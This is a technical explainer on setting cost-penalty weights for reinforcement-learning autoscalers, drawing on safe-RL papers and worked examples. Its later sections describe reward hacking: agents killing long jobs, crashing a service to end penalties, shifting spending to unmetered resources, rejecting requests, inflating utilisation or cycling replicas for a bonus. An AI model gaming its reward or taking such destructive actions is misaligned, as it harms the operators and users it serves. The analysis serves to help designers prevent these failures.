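The same reasoning gives an upper limit on w. An agent that runs one to seven replicas, and loses c of reward for each replica and λ for each step in violation, can save at most 6c per step. If the violation never ends, the penalty is large enough when λ > 6c ÷ γ^H, or w < γ^H ÷ 6. If the violation lasts only one step but the agent keeps saving afterward, the condition becomes w < (1 − γ) × γ^H ÷ 6. The table uses γ = 0.99.

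| H | Delay at 15-second steps | Sufficient C, rewards from 0 to 1 | Limit on w, permanent violation | Limit on w, one-step violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 minutes | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 25 minutes | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.00061 |
| 500 | 2 hours 5 minutes | 151 | 0.0011 | 0.000011 |

The absorbing assumption suits a service that crashes and stays down, but most slow periods end. If a violation lasts only one step, the weight must be 100 times smaller. Both limits are very cautious because they assume that the risky plan uses only one replica throughout while the safe plan needs all seven. The weight w can be larger when the risky plan saves less than this.

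Thomas and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, where a violation usually meant falling over. They used γ = 0.99 and H = 10, and the algorithm recalculated C during training from the lowest and highest rewards so far. The method performed about as well as several other safe-learning methods and had far fewer violations. With such a short horizon, the required penalty is small compared with the range of rewards, so these tests provide little evidence about failures that take hours to develop.

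### Bills that arrive late

Discounting also weakens spending charges that arrive late. With 15-second steps and γ = 0.99, an hour is 240 steps, so a charge that arrives an hour late counts for 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%, of its full value. If violation charges arrive immediately but spending charges arrive an hour late, setting w to 0.01 has the same effect as setting it to about 0.0009 with no delay. In the replica table, the agent would then keep six replicas instead of four.

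Delaying the violation charge has the opposite effect, making the cost penalty too strong. With an hour's delay, a w of 0.01 acts like 0.11, and the agent keeps only three replicas. This could happen if the designer relies on customer complaints or contractual refunds to detect violations instead of measuring response times.

Actual cloud bills take much longer than an hour to arrive. AWS says its cost analysis tool refreshes spending data at least once every 24 hours, and that some data may arrive later. It also updates its detailed cost and usage reports at least once a day until the charges are final. At γ = 0.99, a charge that arrives a day (5,760 steps) late keeps less than a trillionth of a trillionth of its value. An agent that received its cost penalty only from the real bill would therefore learn almost as if capacity were free.

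The designer could multiply late charges to make up for discounting, but the factor needed rises from 11 for an hour's delay to about 10²⁵ for a day's. Raising γ to 0.9999 would let a day-old charge keep 56% of its value, but the agent would still have to work out which of several thousand decisions caused it. It is simpler to calculate the charge at every step from the number of running replicas and their list price, as the basic reward formula does. The operator can later compare these estimates with the real bill and correct the price if discounts or extra fees have made it inaccurate.

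### The smallest sufficient penalty

The bound of Thomas and colleagues does not cover chance events. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose actions sometimes go wrong. It defines the "Minmax penalty" as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the best policies safe, whatever the task rewards. "Safe" here means the agent reaches an unsafe state as rarely as possible, which may still be fairly often if chance strongly affects the outcome.

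They bound this penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter is, roughly, the longest time the agent can take to finish the task. The controllability reflects how much the choice of policy changes the chance of an unsafe ending, and a low value means that a more careful policy may reduce that chance only slightly. A penalty larger than this is sufficient:

(r_max − r_min) × diameter ÷ controllability

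The numerator is the most an agent could gain by taking risks, and the denominator is how much a more careful policy lowers the chance of failure. Suppose an agent can save at most 0.06 per step for 240 steps, or 14.4 in total. A penalty above 144 is enough if the careful policy lowers the chance of failure by ten percentage points, but the penalty has to exceed 1,440 if the reduction is only one point. The replica table follows the same logic, since a replica that prevents few violations is worth keeping only when the penalty for each violation is high.

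In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The researchers varied the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0. Agents trained with penalties near zero took unsafe routes and their runs ended early, while those trained with large penalties took longer to learn. An automatically estimated penalty gave a good balance between failures and training time.

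The researchers then sometimes replaced the agent's chosen move with a random one. When every move worked as intended, a fairly small penalty was enough. As random moves became more common, the algorithm learned a larger penalty, which encouraged longer routes further from the lava. Failures still increased, because the agent started right next to the lava and no penalty could prevent a random first move into it. Unpredictable traffic plays a similar role for an autoscaler, so a violation penalty that works in a simulation with steady traffic may be too small for bursty demand.

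Nangue Tasse and colleagues also show that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large problems. Their practical algorithm estimates the penalty from the values the agent learns during training. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that uses the difference between the agent's highest and lowest estimates of future reward. If those estimates are −1 and −7, the penalty is 6. The method needs no extra settings, and in the paper's tests agents learned safe policies for complex simulated movement tasks.

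These results have two limitations for autoscaling. The original theory covers unsafe states that end the task, whereas a service usually carries on after a slow minute. Its penalty is also meant to minimise failures regardless of the cost of avoiding them, which is not what an operator who loses five cents per violation wants. In the replica table, an agent that minimised violations would run all seven replicas, even though four are best at five cents per violation.

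### Why larger penalties are safe in theory but can hurt training

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough to prevent failures when actions have predictable results, failure is avoidable, and any failure that becomes unavoidable happens within a fixed time. Any larger penalty also works, and the agent still does its task as well as the safety limit allows. This is because once the best policy never fails, it never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty from 200 to 2,000 lowers the total reward of unsafe policies but not of the best one.

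The threshold depends on both the delay and the rest of the reward. In one example, a simulated satellite has to reach a particular orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. Any positive penalty is enough if the satellite earns a reward only for reaching the right position at rest, but the penalty has to be at least 111 if it earns a reward whenever it is near that position, even at a dangerous speed. A reward for high CPU utilisation could similarly raise the penalty an autoscaler needs, because the autoscaler would also earn that reward while a service is heading towards overload.

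A longer time horizon doesn't always help. When a violation lasts one step and H is 10, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the limit on w from 0.0015 to 0.00017, because the agent counts savings over a much longer period but is still penalised for the violation only once. Massiani and colleagues found the same effect in a simple example where safe behaviour earned negative rewards, as it does for an autoscaler charged for every replica.

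The theorem also requires zero failures, while most SLOs tolerate some. Suppose the operator in the replica example allows violations in 2% of steps. With three replicas the violation rate is 5%, which is too high, and with four it is 1%, which is lower than necessary. The cheapest solution runs three replicas a quarter of the time and four for the rest, which gives exactly 2%. No fixed w reliably produces this mixture. Four replicas earn the higher reward when w is below 0.04, and three do when it is above. At exactly 0.04 the two earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the right mixture over running three all the time. Massiani and colleagues prove the general point with a similar example and conclude that penalties alone suit tasks that allow some risk poorly.

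The shape of the penalty can also prevent it from enforcing a limit. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties, such as quadratic ones, typically enforce a limit exactly only as their weight approaches infinity. Suppose that exceeding the latency target by a fraction s saves 0.1 × s and incurs a penalty of ρ × s². The best choice is then s = 0.05 ÷ ρ. With a 500-millisecond target, latency is 525 milliseconds when ρ is 1 and 502.5 milliseconds when ρ is 10, and no finite ρ brings it down to 500. A linear penalty of ρ × s keeps latency at the target once ρ exceeds 0.1.

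Very large penalties cause trouble mainly because a real agent has to learn from limited experience. According to *CSPO*, they can make the training signal noisier and the agent too cautious. In the replica example, the chance of a violation with six replicas is 0.0005 per step, so about 89% of one-hour runs have none. At w = 0.001, running six replicas for the hour subtracts 1.44 from the score. If the violation charge is 1, one violation is a noticeable but moderate setback. If the charge is 1,000, one violation subtracts almost 700 times as much as the hour's capacity, and a run's score depends almost entirely on whether it happened to include a violation.

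Dividing all rewards by 1,000 doesn't solve this, because it brings the violation charge back to 1 but also reduces the charge per replica from 0.001 to 0.000001. A neural network's estimation errors can easily hide differences that small, so the agent may never learn which replicas it can do without. It may also stop trying lower replica counts after a few heavily penalized violations, and so never discover that four would have been enough.

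Neural networks also weaken the theoretical guarantee. The proof relies on the agent valuing safe and unsafe situations independently, but a network uses the same parameters for both, so a huge penalty on an overloaded service can lower the value it estimates for a healthy one. Massiani and colleagues say it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in this case. They consider it reasonable to choose the smallest penalty that is large enough, as engineers do in classical optimisation.

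A smaller penalty may be enough if the designer applies it to the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable. For example, if a growing queue of requests leads to a permanent outage two hours later, the designer can penalise the queue as soon as the outage becomes unavoidable. In the example with seven replicas, shortening the delay before the penalty from 500 steps to ten raises the limit on w from 0.0011 to 0.15.

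## What happens when the cost penalty is too weak or too strong?

A calculation can give the best policy for each spending weight, but a trained agent may not find that policy. Experiments that vary the weight show where training goes wrong. Some of them use cloud services, but those that test the widest range of weights use simulated robots and small grid worlds. They penalise dangerous or strenuous behaviour instead of spending, so their results only partly apply to spending.

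### When extra capacity is almost free

Santos, Reppas and colleagues, in *Can Reinforcement Learning be Generalized for Efficient Auto-Scaling in Containerized Clouds?*, trained agents to scale two demonstration applications on Kubernetes: a database made up of two services and an online shop made up of eleven. Each service could have one to eight replicas. The reward is a weighted sum of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

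r = ω_c × cost score + ω_l × latency score + ω_r × resource score

The cost score falls from 1 to 0 as the total number of replicas rises from its minimum to its maximum. The latency score falls from 1 at zero latency to 0 at a threshold, which is 250 milliseconds for the database and three seconds for the shop. Santos and colleagues compared five sets of weights. Three put all the weight on a single score, and the other two put half on cost or latency and split the rest equally.

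The agent with all its weight on latency ran an average of 7.4 replicas, while the agent with all its weight on cost ran 3.56. Because the latency agent's reward ignores spending, adding a replica improves the reward even if it shortens the response time by only a tenth of a millisecond. Removing a replica that makes no difference to the response time doesn't improve the reward, so how much the agent over-provisions depends on chance and the operator's limits.

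In the mixed settings, the database can have between two and 16 replicas, so each extra one lowers the cost score by a fourteenth. With half the weight on cost and a quarter on latency, an extra replica has to cut latency by about 36 milliseconds to offset this. With the two weights swapped, 9 milliseconds is enough. These figures leave out the resource score, which pushes the agent towards more replicas. Santos and colleagues intended it to encourage efficient use of resources, but the formula is 1 minus the average CPU utilisation. The score is therefore highest when the processors are idle, and an operator who gave it more weight to reduce waste would probably increase waste.

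The latency score is also flat above the 250-millisecond threshold, where it stays at 0. If one more replica would cut the database's latency from 600 milliseconds to 400, the latency score doesn't change and the cost score falls. The agent gains nothing until it adds enough replicas to get below 250 milliseconds. It can add several at once, which makes that gain easier to discover.

The experiment is better evidence of over-provisioning than of starvation. Even the cost agent's replicas used an average of only 24.45% of the CPU they requested, so by that measure the application was not short of capacity.

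### When the reward goes flat once the service is fast enough

A weight can be above zero and still be too small to have much effect. Bellal, Lahlou and colleagues (2026), in *K8S Power Irrigation*, describe an agent that saves electricity on Kubernetes servers by changing processor speed. It faces the same trade-off between latency and consumption as a resource-scaling agent, although it doesn't add or remove replicas. It controls the frequency of the processor core that runs the service and the frequency of the "uncore", the part of the chip that all cores share, which includes the memory controllers and the largest cache.

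The agent's final adjustment earns one of two rewards, apart from a small extra penalty for lowering both frequencies during a violation:

- SLO met: r = 1 − |g| + w_c × (1 − a_c) + w_u × (1 − a_u)
- SLO missed: r = −(2 + g)

Here g is the gap between the measured latency and its target, as a fraction of the target and rounded to steps of 10%. a_c and a_u are the core and uncore frequencies on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 2 (highest), and the weights w_c and w_u set the value of lowering each frequency. Bellal and colleagues made w_u twice as large as w_c because the uncore strongly affects the chip's total power use. They compared three pairs of weights.

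The table shows what the formula implies for each pair, assuming an evenly spaced frequency scale. The last column applies to a heavily loaded service that barely meets its target at full speed.

| w_c, w_u | Gain from lowering the core by 0.2 GHz | Gain from full speed to lowest speed | Advantage of meeting the SLO at full speed over missing it by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
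| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.1 |

With the smallest weights, lowering the core frequency by one step adds 0.025 to the reward, while a one-step change in the latency gap changes it by 0.1. A learning algorithm has to detect that small gain among much larger changes caused by traffic and measurement noise. Bellal and colleagues found that the two smaller pairs of weights flattened the reward curve once the service met its SLO, which weakened the incentive to scale down. They chose (1, 2), with which the reward peaked at the lowest core frequency that met the SLO and then fell roughly in a straight line as the frequency rose.

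They based this choice on plots of the reward over recorded measurements, without training a separate agent for each pair. The plots show that the incentive is weak, but not how much power an agent trained with (0.1, 0.2) would have wasted. Such an agent might still have found the right setting after longer training, because the peak stays in or near the same place.

The last column shows the drawback of the stronger incentive. With (1, 2), the heavily loaded service scores −2 when it meets the SLO at full speed and −2.1 when it misses it by 10%. Meeting the SLO still scores higher, as it should, but small estimation errors could reverse the order. The designer could restore the margin by also increasing the violation penalty, for example by replacing the 2 in the second formula with 5.

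In tests, the agent with these weights cut power use by 23% to 30% compared with running at maximum frequency, and kept violations below 2% to 3%. Bellal and colleagues also trained a simpler agent on an equivalent reward. It chose both frequencies in one step instead of making a coarse adjustment and then a fine one. On one processor-heavy workload, the simpler agent set the frequencies too low and violated the latency target the whole time, exceeding it by 58% on average. On the same workload, the two-stage agent kept latency 3% below the target and saved about 30% of the power. The comparison slightly favours the two-stage agent, which could make six adjustments per load period to the simpler agent's three. Even so, a starved service doesn't necessarily mean that the cost penalty is too strong, because the learning method may be at fault.

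### Starved services and late scaling

When the penalty really is too strong, the damage depends on how the reward measures slowness. Kobei, Seilova and Kashaganova, in *Deep reinforcement learning for cost-efficient resource management in hybrid cloud environments*, trained an agent that sends each incoming job to one of three places. The company's own servers cost almost nothing extra but have limited room, so jobs may have to queue. Rented on-demand machines are reliable and expensive. Spot machines are cheap, but the provider can take them back at any time, and the job then restarts on an on-demand machine. The reward for each job is:

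r = −(α × latency + β × cost)

The best choice is always an on-demand machine, at the highest possible cost, when β is zero, and always the company's own servers, however long the queue, when α is zero. When both are positive, β ÷ α is the number of seconds of delay the agent should accept to save a dollar. For example, if an on-demand machine would cost two cents more for a job, the agent should accept up to two seconds of extra waiting at a ratio of 100 and up to 200 seconds at a ratio of 10,000.

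Because the latency penalty has no upper limit, a growing queue eventually makes the rented machine the better choice at any finite ratio. A fixed penalty per violation doesn't guarantee this, because it stays the same however long the queue gets. The agent of Kobei and colleagues spent 36% less than a policy of using only on-demand machines. Its average latency was 1.076 seconds, and 95% of jobs finished within 3.385 seconds. The reward had no separate penalty for missing an SLO, so the weights alone determine whether those delays are acceptable.

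A strong penalty can also stop an agent from preparing for a surge, even when the service looks healthy most of the time. Suppose the shop may need three extra replicas for a flash sale, and each takes two minutes, or eight steps, to start. If the agent waits for the traffic, the shop has eight violations. If it starts the replicas two minutes early, it uses 24 extra replica-steps. When the sale is certain, preparing is worthwhile at any w below 8 ÷ 24, or about 0.33.

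Most warning signs are less reliable. Suppose a small rise in traffic leads to a surge one time in ten, and after each false alarm the three replicas run idle for ten minutes, or 120 replica-steps. Preparing then uses 110.4 replica-steps on average (a tenth of 24 plus nine tenths of 120) and prevents 0.8 violations, so it is worthwhile only if w is below about 0.007. A w of 0.01, which gave a sensible four replicas under steady traffic in the earlier table, makes the agent ignore this warning and scale only after the surge has begun.

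That may be right if 0.01 reflects the shop's real costs, because ten false alarms then cost more than eight slow steps. But an operator who chose the weight by looking at steady traffic may be surprised by how the agent handles surges, and should check both. Surges are also rare in most training data, so an agent that prepares for them incurs the idle cost many times before it gets any benefit. It may learn to wait even at weights where preparing would be better.

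### Agents that avoid cost before they learn the task

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of an agent that stops learning because its penalty is too strong. In the Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" earns reward for running in a wide circle but is supposed to stay inside a safe region narrower than the circle. Each step in the unsafe area has a constraint cost of 1. To give the robot some warning, the researchers added the predicted probability that it would soon enter the unsafe area to this cost.

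They subtracted this constraint cost from the reward with fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50 and trained agents with a standard reinforcement-learning method. With a weight of 1, the agents maximised their reward but accumulated "massive constraint costs". With a weight of 5, they kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. A weight of 50 doesn't solve this problem, because it penalises the same behaviour ten times as heavily as 5. If a workable fixed weight exists for this task, it probably lies between 1 and 5.

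The result at 5 looks more like a failure of learning than a correct response to the reward. The method the paper is named after, which recalculates the weight at each update, kept the constraint cost close to the limit on the same task without giving up reward, so good policies existed. But a robot has to stumble for a long time before it can run, and until then it collects penalties and almost no reward. Staying near the starting point avoids the penalties at once, and after the agent settles on that, it stops making the attempts it could learn from.

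Achiam and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the weight gradually during training. In Ant-Circle, the agent stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The constraint cost then jumped, because a running robot leaves the safe region much more often, and the weight could not rise fast enough. A weight that is sufficient early in training may therefore become far too weak as the agent improves. Starting with a high weight doesn't solve this. In two simpler tasks, a starting weight of 1,000 kept the agent within its limit but substantially reduced its reward.

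*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, in which an agent has to cross a square area with a puddle in the middle. The agent earns 100 for reaching the far corner, loses 0.1 per step and may take at most eight steps in the puddle. One of the paper's two proposed methods always kept to the puddle limit but never reached the corner.

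An autoscaler could fail in the same way. Early in training, it adds replicas more or less at random. Each added replica always brings an immediate penalty, but it prevents a violation only if it arrives when traffic is high. It is therefore easier for the agent to learn to run fewer replicas than to learn when to add them, although the second lesson is more valuable. However, while the ant earns nothing by standing still, an autoscaler that runs too few replicas keeps incurring violation penalties, which give it a reason to try something else. This protection is weakest when violations are rare or when w is so high that the penalties for them hardly matter.

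Jiang and colleagues suggest searching for a suitable weight by either raising it gradually from zero until the agent keeps to the limit, or lowering it from a large value if the agent becomes too cautious. For an autoscaler, the gradual increase lets the agent first learn how replicas affect latency while the penalty for using them is small. But the agent may waste a lot of money early on, so the training should take place in a simulator.

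### How wide is the range of workable weights?

In Ant-Circle, multiplying the weight by five takes it from much too weak to much too strong. In other tasks, a wider range of weights works. Jiang and colleagues tested weights of 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10 on an eight-by-eight grid, where the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The shortest route goes through pits, and each pit adds between 1 and 1.5 to the constraint cost, which should not exceed 2 on average. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 all gave good results, while 0.001 had almost the same effect as 0. In a driving simulation, where the constraint limited how long a car could speed in the right-hand lane, the researchers identified only 1 as a good weight. With larger weights, the agent behaved almost as if it were never allowed to exceed the limit, even by chance.

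The wide range in the grid has two likely explanations. First, the penalty applies only when a run's total constraint cost exceeds the limit, so an agent that stays within the limit gets the same score at a weight of 1 as at a weight of 10. In Ant-Circle, by contrast, the penalty applied from the first unit of constraint cost. Second, the agent in the grid, separately from the reward, estimated the future constraint cost of each action and chose among those expected to stay within the limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a penalty alone would work over such a wide range.

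Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested the widest range of penalty weights in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*. They trained agents to move five simulated robots, with a limit of 0.4 on the motors' average torque, or turning force. The eight weights ran from 0.00001 to 100, each ten times the previous one. Weights up to 0.1 usually led to higher rewards but larger violations of the limit, while weights of 1 and above usually led to smaller violations but worse movement.

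No single weight worked well for all five robots. Agents with weights of 0.00001 and 0.0001 scored about 4,000 with the ant and 7,500 with a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, while for a swimming robot Hu and colleagues point to a weight of 0.1, which scored 200. They selected 0.001 as the best fixed weight for a later comparison, but with it only the ant stayed within the torque limit. A weight copied from another team's service may also work badly, because the right value depends on how each service responds to capacity.

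Raising the weight didn't always reduce violations, either. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, violations on three of the robots fell early in training and then rose again. Hu and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which combines a learning agent with a population of controllers that evolve by selection. The penalty applied only to the learning agent. The controllers were selected for reward alone, and the agent learned mainly from their experience. A company could create a similar conflict by training a cost-aware agent mostly on records from an old autoscaler that didn't account for price.

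The numbers in these studies don't apply to an autoscaler. A weight of 5 in Ant-Circle sets the trade-off between metres run and steps in an unsafe area, and it would change if the designer measured either one differently. The way behaviour changes as the weight rises can carry over. Torque is the closest match to spending, since a robot can't move without using some, just as a service can't run without paying for some capacity. Unsafe areas are a poorer match because a robot can avoid them completely. A charge per replica affects every policy, so an autoscaler with such a charge doesn't have the wide range of safe weights found in the grid world. Charging only for spending above a budget may widen the range of workable weights, but it gives the agent no incentive to save money below the budget.

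Autoscalers should nevertheless be less prone than the ant to a sudden collapse when they choose among replica counts. In the replica table, the best count fell gradually as w rose, because each additional replica prevents fewer violations than the one before. Collapse is more likely when the benefit comes all at once, such as when a surge needs three replicas at the same time or a long calculation has no value until it finishes.

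### When stopping becomes the best move

Long calculations carry another risk, because an agent that can end a task can also stop its own penalties. A small grid in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* illustrates this. The grid is four cells wide and three high, with one blocked cell. The top-right cell is an exit with a reward of +1, and the cell below it is an exit with a reward of −1. The agent receives a penalty for every move until it reaches an exit. In the textbook, moves sometimes slip sideways, but this example assumes that every move succeeds, to keep the sums simple.

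The bottom-left corner is five moves from the good exit and four from the bad one. The bottom-right corner is directly below the bad exit, so it is one move from the bad exit and four from the good one.

| Charge per move | Bottom left: good exit | Bottom left: bad exit | Bottom right: good exit | Bottom right: bad exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.80 | −1.16 | 0.84 | −1.04 |
| 1 | −4 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
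| 3 | −14 | −13 | −11 | −4 |

With a penalty of 0.04 per move, the agent should always go to the good exit. At 1, an agent in the bottom-right corner does better by taking the bad exit, because the penalty for three more moves exceeds the difference in reward between the exits. At 3, the bad exit is better from both corners. The agent now gains by failing quickly because each extra move is penalized so heavily, even though the reward for the bad exit has not increased.

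An agent that manages batch jobs is in the same position if it is allowed to kill them. Suppose it earns a reward of 10 for finishing a job, with a penalty of 2 for killing one and 1 for each machine-hour. Ignoring discounting, a job with h hours left is worth 10 − h if it finishes and −2 if the agent kills it, so the agent maximizes its reward by killing every job with more than 12 hours left. If the designer doubles the hourly penalty to save money, the limit drops to six hours. Work already done makes no difference, so even at the original penalty the agent would kill a job that has run for 100 hours and needs another 13, wasting the 100 hours.

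Killing a job can be right when finishing it would cost more than the result is worth. But if the cost penalty is too strong, the agent also kills jobs that the operator would willingly pay for, starting with the longest. Killing these jobs may not save money, because users are likely to submit them again. A similar loss occurs in the simulator of Kobei and colleagues, where a job restarted after a provider takes back a spot machine has about twice the latency and cost.

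To stop the agent from killing jobs to avoid their running costs, a penalty alone has to exceed the largest possible remaining cost of a job minus the reward for finishing it. If a job can have up to 200 hours left at a cost of 1 per hour, and the reward for finishing is 10, the penalty must be more than 190. A simpler solution is to not let the agent kill jobs at all, or to let it kill only those that a person has marked as expendable.

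Even an agent without that power can benefit from crashing the service if a crash ends the training run. In the replica example with w at 0.01, the average reward with four replicas is −0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return from running the service well forever is −0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −5. A crash that incurs one violation penalty and ends the run gives a return of about −1, so the agent should crash the service as soon as it can. At a w of 0.1, the best steady policy has a return of −35, which makes the incentive to crash much stronger.

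The designer can remove this incentive by letting the simulated run continue after a crash and penalizing the violation at every step. If the service never recovers, the total is then −100, far worse than −5. The designer can also add a constant to every reward so that normal operation receives a positive reward. With 0.1 added, running four replicas yields 0.05 per step, which the agent loses if the service crashes. In a run of fixed length, the constant doesn't change which policy is best. It does when the agent controls the length, and it can give the agent a reason to prolong the run. For example, an agent that receives a positive reward for every step of a batch job has a reason never to let the job finish.

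## How can a scaling agent collect reward without saving money?

An agent that keeps a batch job running because every extra step earns reward is reward hacking, which means it scores well on the reward as written but fails at what the operator wanted. A spending weight w that is too high or too low is a different fault, because the reward still measures the right things and adjusting w fixes it. Reward hacking of a cost penalty usually starts with a measurement that doesn't track the actual bill. Raising w then gives the agent more reward for lowering that measurement by any available means, and setting w to zero removes the reason to save at all.

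*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three types. In misweighting, the reward contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity in place of the goal, such as average speed when the goal is short journey times. In a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity in only part of the system. All three can lead to reward hacking, but changing a weight fixes only misweighting.

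### Spending that the meter misses

If the penalty per replica does not depend on replica size, an agent can reduce its penalty while spending more. Suppose the online shop can use small replicas at $0.12 an hour, or large ones with four times the capacity at $0.48. In the evening, it can run six small replicas for $0.72 an hour or two large ones for $0.96. At 0.01 per replica-step, the penalty is 0.06 per step with the small replicas and 0.02 with the large ones. Switching to the large ones therefore cuts the penalty by two thirds but raises the bill by a third. Raising w strengthens the incentive to choose the more expensive large replicas.

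An agent can also move work to resources that its reward doesn't count. If the reward counts only web replicas, an agent with enough freedom could shift computation to a database, a serverless function or another team's servers. An agent that can only add and remove identical replicas cannot do this.

An autoscaler might collect reward by shifting costs to resources that the reward doesn't count. This is only a possibility for autoscalers, but Pan and colleagues documented a similar failure in simulated traffic. The goal was to keep journeys short and acceleration low across the whole road network, but the reward measured speed only near a motorway junction. Performance on the real goal dropped sharply as the agents' neural networks grew. Operators can prevent this by pricing every resource the agent can affect, using list prices because the actual bill arrives too late for training.

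### Utilisation without savings

Kumar and colleagues reward their agent for CPU utilisation, the processing capacity in use divided by the capacity allocated. Their simulated cluster has seven machines, each of which starts with two replicas and can run up to eight. An operator who rents whole machines pays the same for all seven whether they run 14 replicas or 28. If the work would fully occupy 10.5 replicas, utilisation is 37.5% with 28 replicas and 75% with 14. Cutting from 28 to 14 therefore raises the reward by 0.375 per step without saving anything. The operator saves money only when someone moves the remaining replicas onto fewer machines and returns the empty ones.

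An agent that sets CPU limits can also collect reward without saving money. FIRM's reward divides usage by the limit, so if a program uses one CPU, lowering its limit from two CPUs to 1.25 raises utilisation from 50% to 80%. Other programs can use the freed capacity on a busy shared cluster, but if the machine has nothing else to run, the capacity stays idle and the bill doesn't change.

An agent could also raise utilisation by creating useless work instead of shrinking the allocation. The serverless agent of Shaikh and colleagues chooses a multiplier as well as a utilisation target. In the tests, the multiplier sets whether the service receives one, two or three times the number of requests in the recorded traffic. Doubling the requests would raise the utilisation of the same replicas without serving any more real customers. Shaikh and colleagues describe the lowest setting as a way to avoid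 adding load during an overload, and they don't report the agent using the higher settings to improve its score. Both ways of raising utilisation without saving money are therefore possible under these rewards, but neither is documented.

### Fast responses for fewer requests

If the reward measures response times only for accepted requests, an agent can improve them by rejecting some requests. Suppose the shop has three replicas in the evening and the agent rejects half of the 540 requests that arrive each minute. Each replica then handles 90 requests a minute, and 95% of the accepted requests finish within about 118 milliseconds, just as they would with six replicas and no rejections. The capacity charge is half that of six replicas, but every second shopper gets an error message.

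The SLO in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues prevents this because it also requires that fewer than 5% of requests fail. It doesn't necessarily prevent delays outside the measured interval, since an agent could hold requests in a queue before timing starts.

A separate score for successful requests helps only if its weight is large enough. In the reward used by Shaikh and colleagues, the success score is 1 when at least 99% of requests succeed, and otherwise the logarithm of the share that succeeds. If half the requests fail, the score falls to −0.69 (taking natural logarithms), which lowers the weighted reward by 0.20. Raising the latency score from its minimum to its maximum adds 1.1. An agent that ended a severe overload by rejecting half the requests would therefore gain about 0.9 per step. Their agent can't do this, because even its lowest setting admits all the recorded traffic,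 but the same formula would be risky for an agent that can reject requests. A larger weight on success would reduce the incentive.

Pan and colleagues documented this kind of behaviour in the same traffic simulation, where cars from a slip road join a busy motorway, but with a different faulty reward. Their agent controlled some of the joining cars and was still meant to keep journeys short, but it was rewarded for average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to let the cars join, which slightly slowed those already on the motorway. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the average journey took longer because some passengers never got onto it.

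### Penalties with a ceiling

When a reward caps the penalty for slow service, harm beyond the cap adds no further penalty. RAPID's penalty, the ratio of latency to its target, stops rising at 2.5. Suppose an agent with this penalty divides capacity among three services, and each takes twice its target time. The total penalty is 6. If the agent starves one service until it takes 50 times its target, and this brings the other two within theirs, the penalty falls to 2.5. The agent can also lower its penalty by concentrating slow service in fewer steps. Ten steps at 1.5 times the target incur a total penalty of 15, while one step at 30 times the target incurs 2.5.

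There is no evidence that RAPID's agent behaves this way, and parts of the design discourage it. Penney and colleagues give each high-priority workload its own controller, so no controller can gain by sacrificing one such workload for another. They also withhold the reward for background jobs during a violation. Their test measure averages the excess over the latency target without capping it, so if an agent concentrated the damage, the damage would show up in the results.

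The latency score of Shaikh and colleagues has a floor of −1, which it reaches at 250 milliseconds if the formula measures latency in seconds. Beyond that point, the reward doesn't penalise further delay until a request takes longer than 20 seconds, when it counts as a failure and lowers the success score.

### A target the agent sets for itself

The same agent can raise its efficiency score by choosing a target closer to its actual CPU utilisation. The table shows the score for a service running at 16% utilisation.

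| Chosen target | Efficiency score | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The trained agents chose the 30% target in most steps, with every random seed and on both test clusters. They ran at about 16% utilisation with an average of 11.7 replicas.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested the trained network with only the latest observation as input, instead of the last eight. This version chose the 90% target. On the same traffic, it used about seven replicas, compared with about 24 for the full agent, and ran them at around 55% utilisation. Its average response time stayed within the 50-millisecond limit in almost 98% of steps. Yet its rewards on the two clusters were 0.59 and 0.57, compared with 0.75 and 0.74 for the full agent.

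The formula gives an efficiency score of 0.61 for 55% utilisation with a target of 90%, and 0.92 for 16% utilisation with a target of 30%. If the full agent ran at its usual 16% in this test, the difference in efficiency scores accounts for roughly half of the gap in reward, even though the full agent used more than three times as many replicas.

The loophole certainly exists, but the agent's choice of a low target doesn't prove that it learned to exploit it. A low target also makes Kubernetes add capacity earlier, and the reward weights fast responses more than twice as heavily as efficiency, so latency alone might explain the choice. Retraining the agent with efficiency measured against a fixed level would separate the two explanations.

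### A bonus for removing replicas

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to guide learning. A designer might add a bonus of 0.05 each time the agent removes a replica, hoping it will learn to scale down sooner. With w at 0.01 per replica-step, the agent can then gain 0.04 per cycle by adding a replica it doesn't need, running it for one step at a penalty of 0.01, and removing it to collect the bonus.

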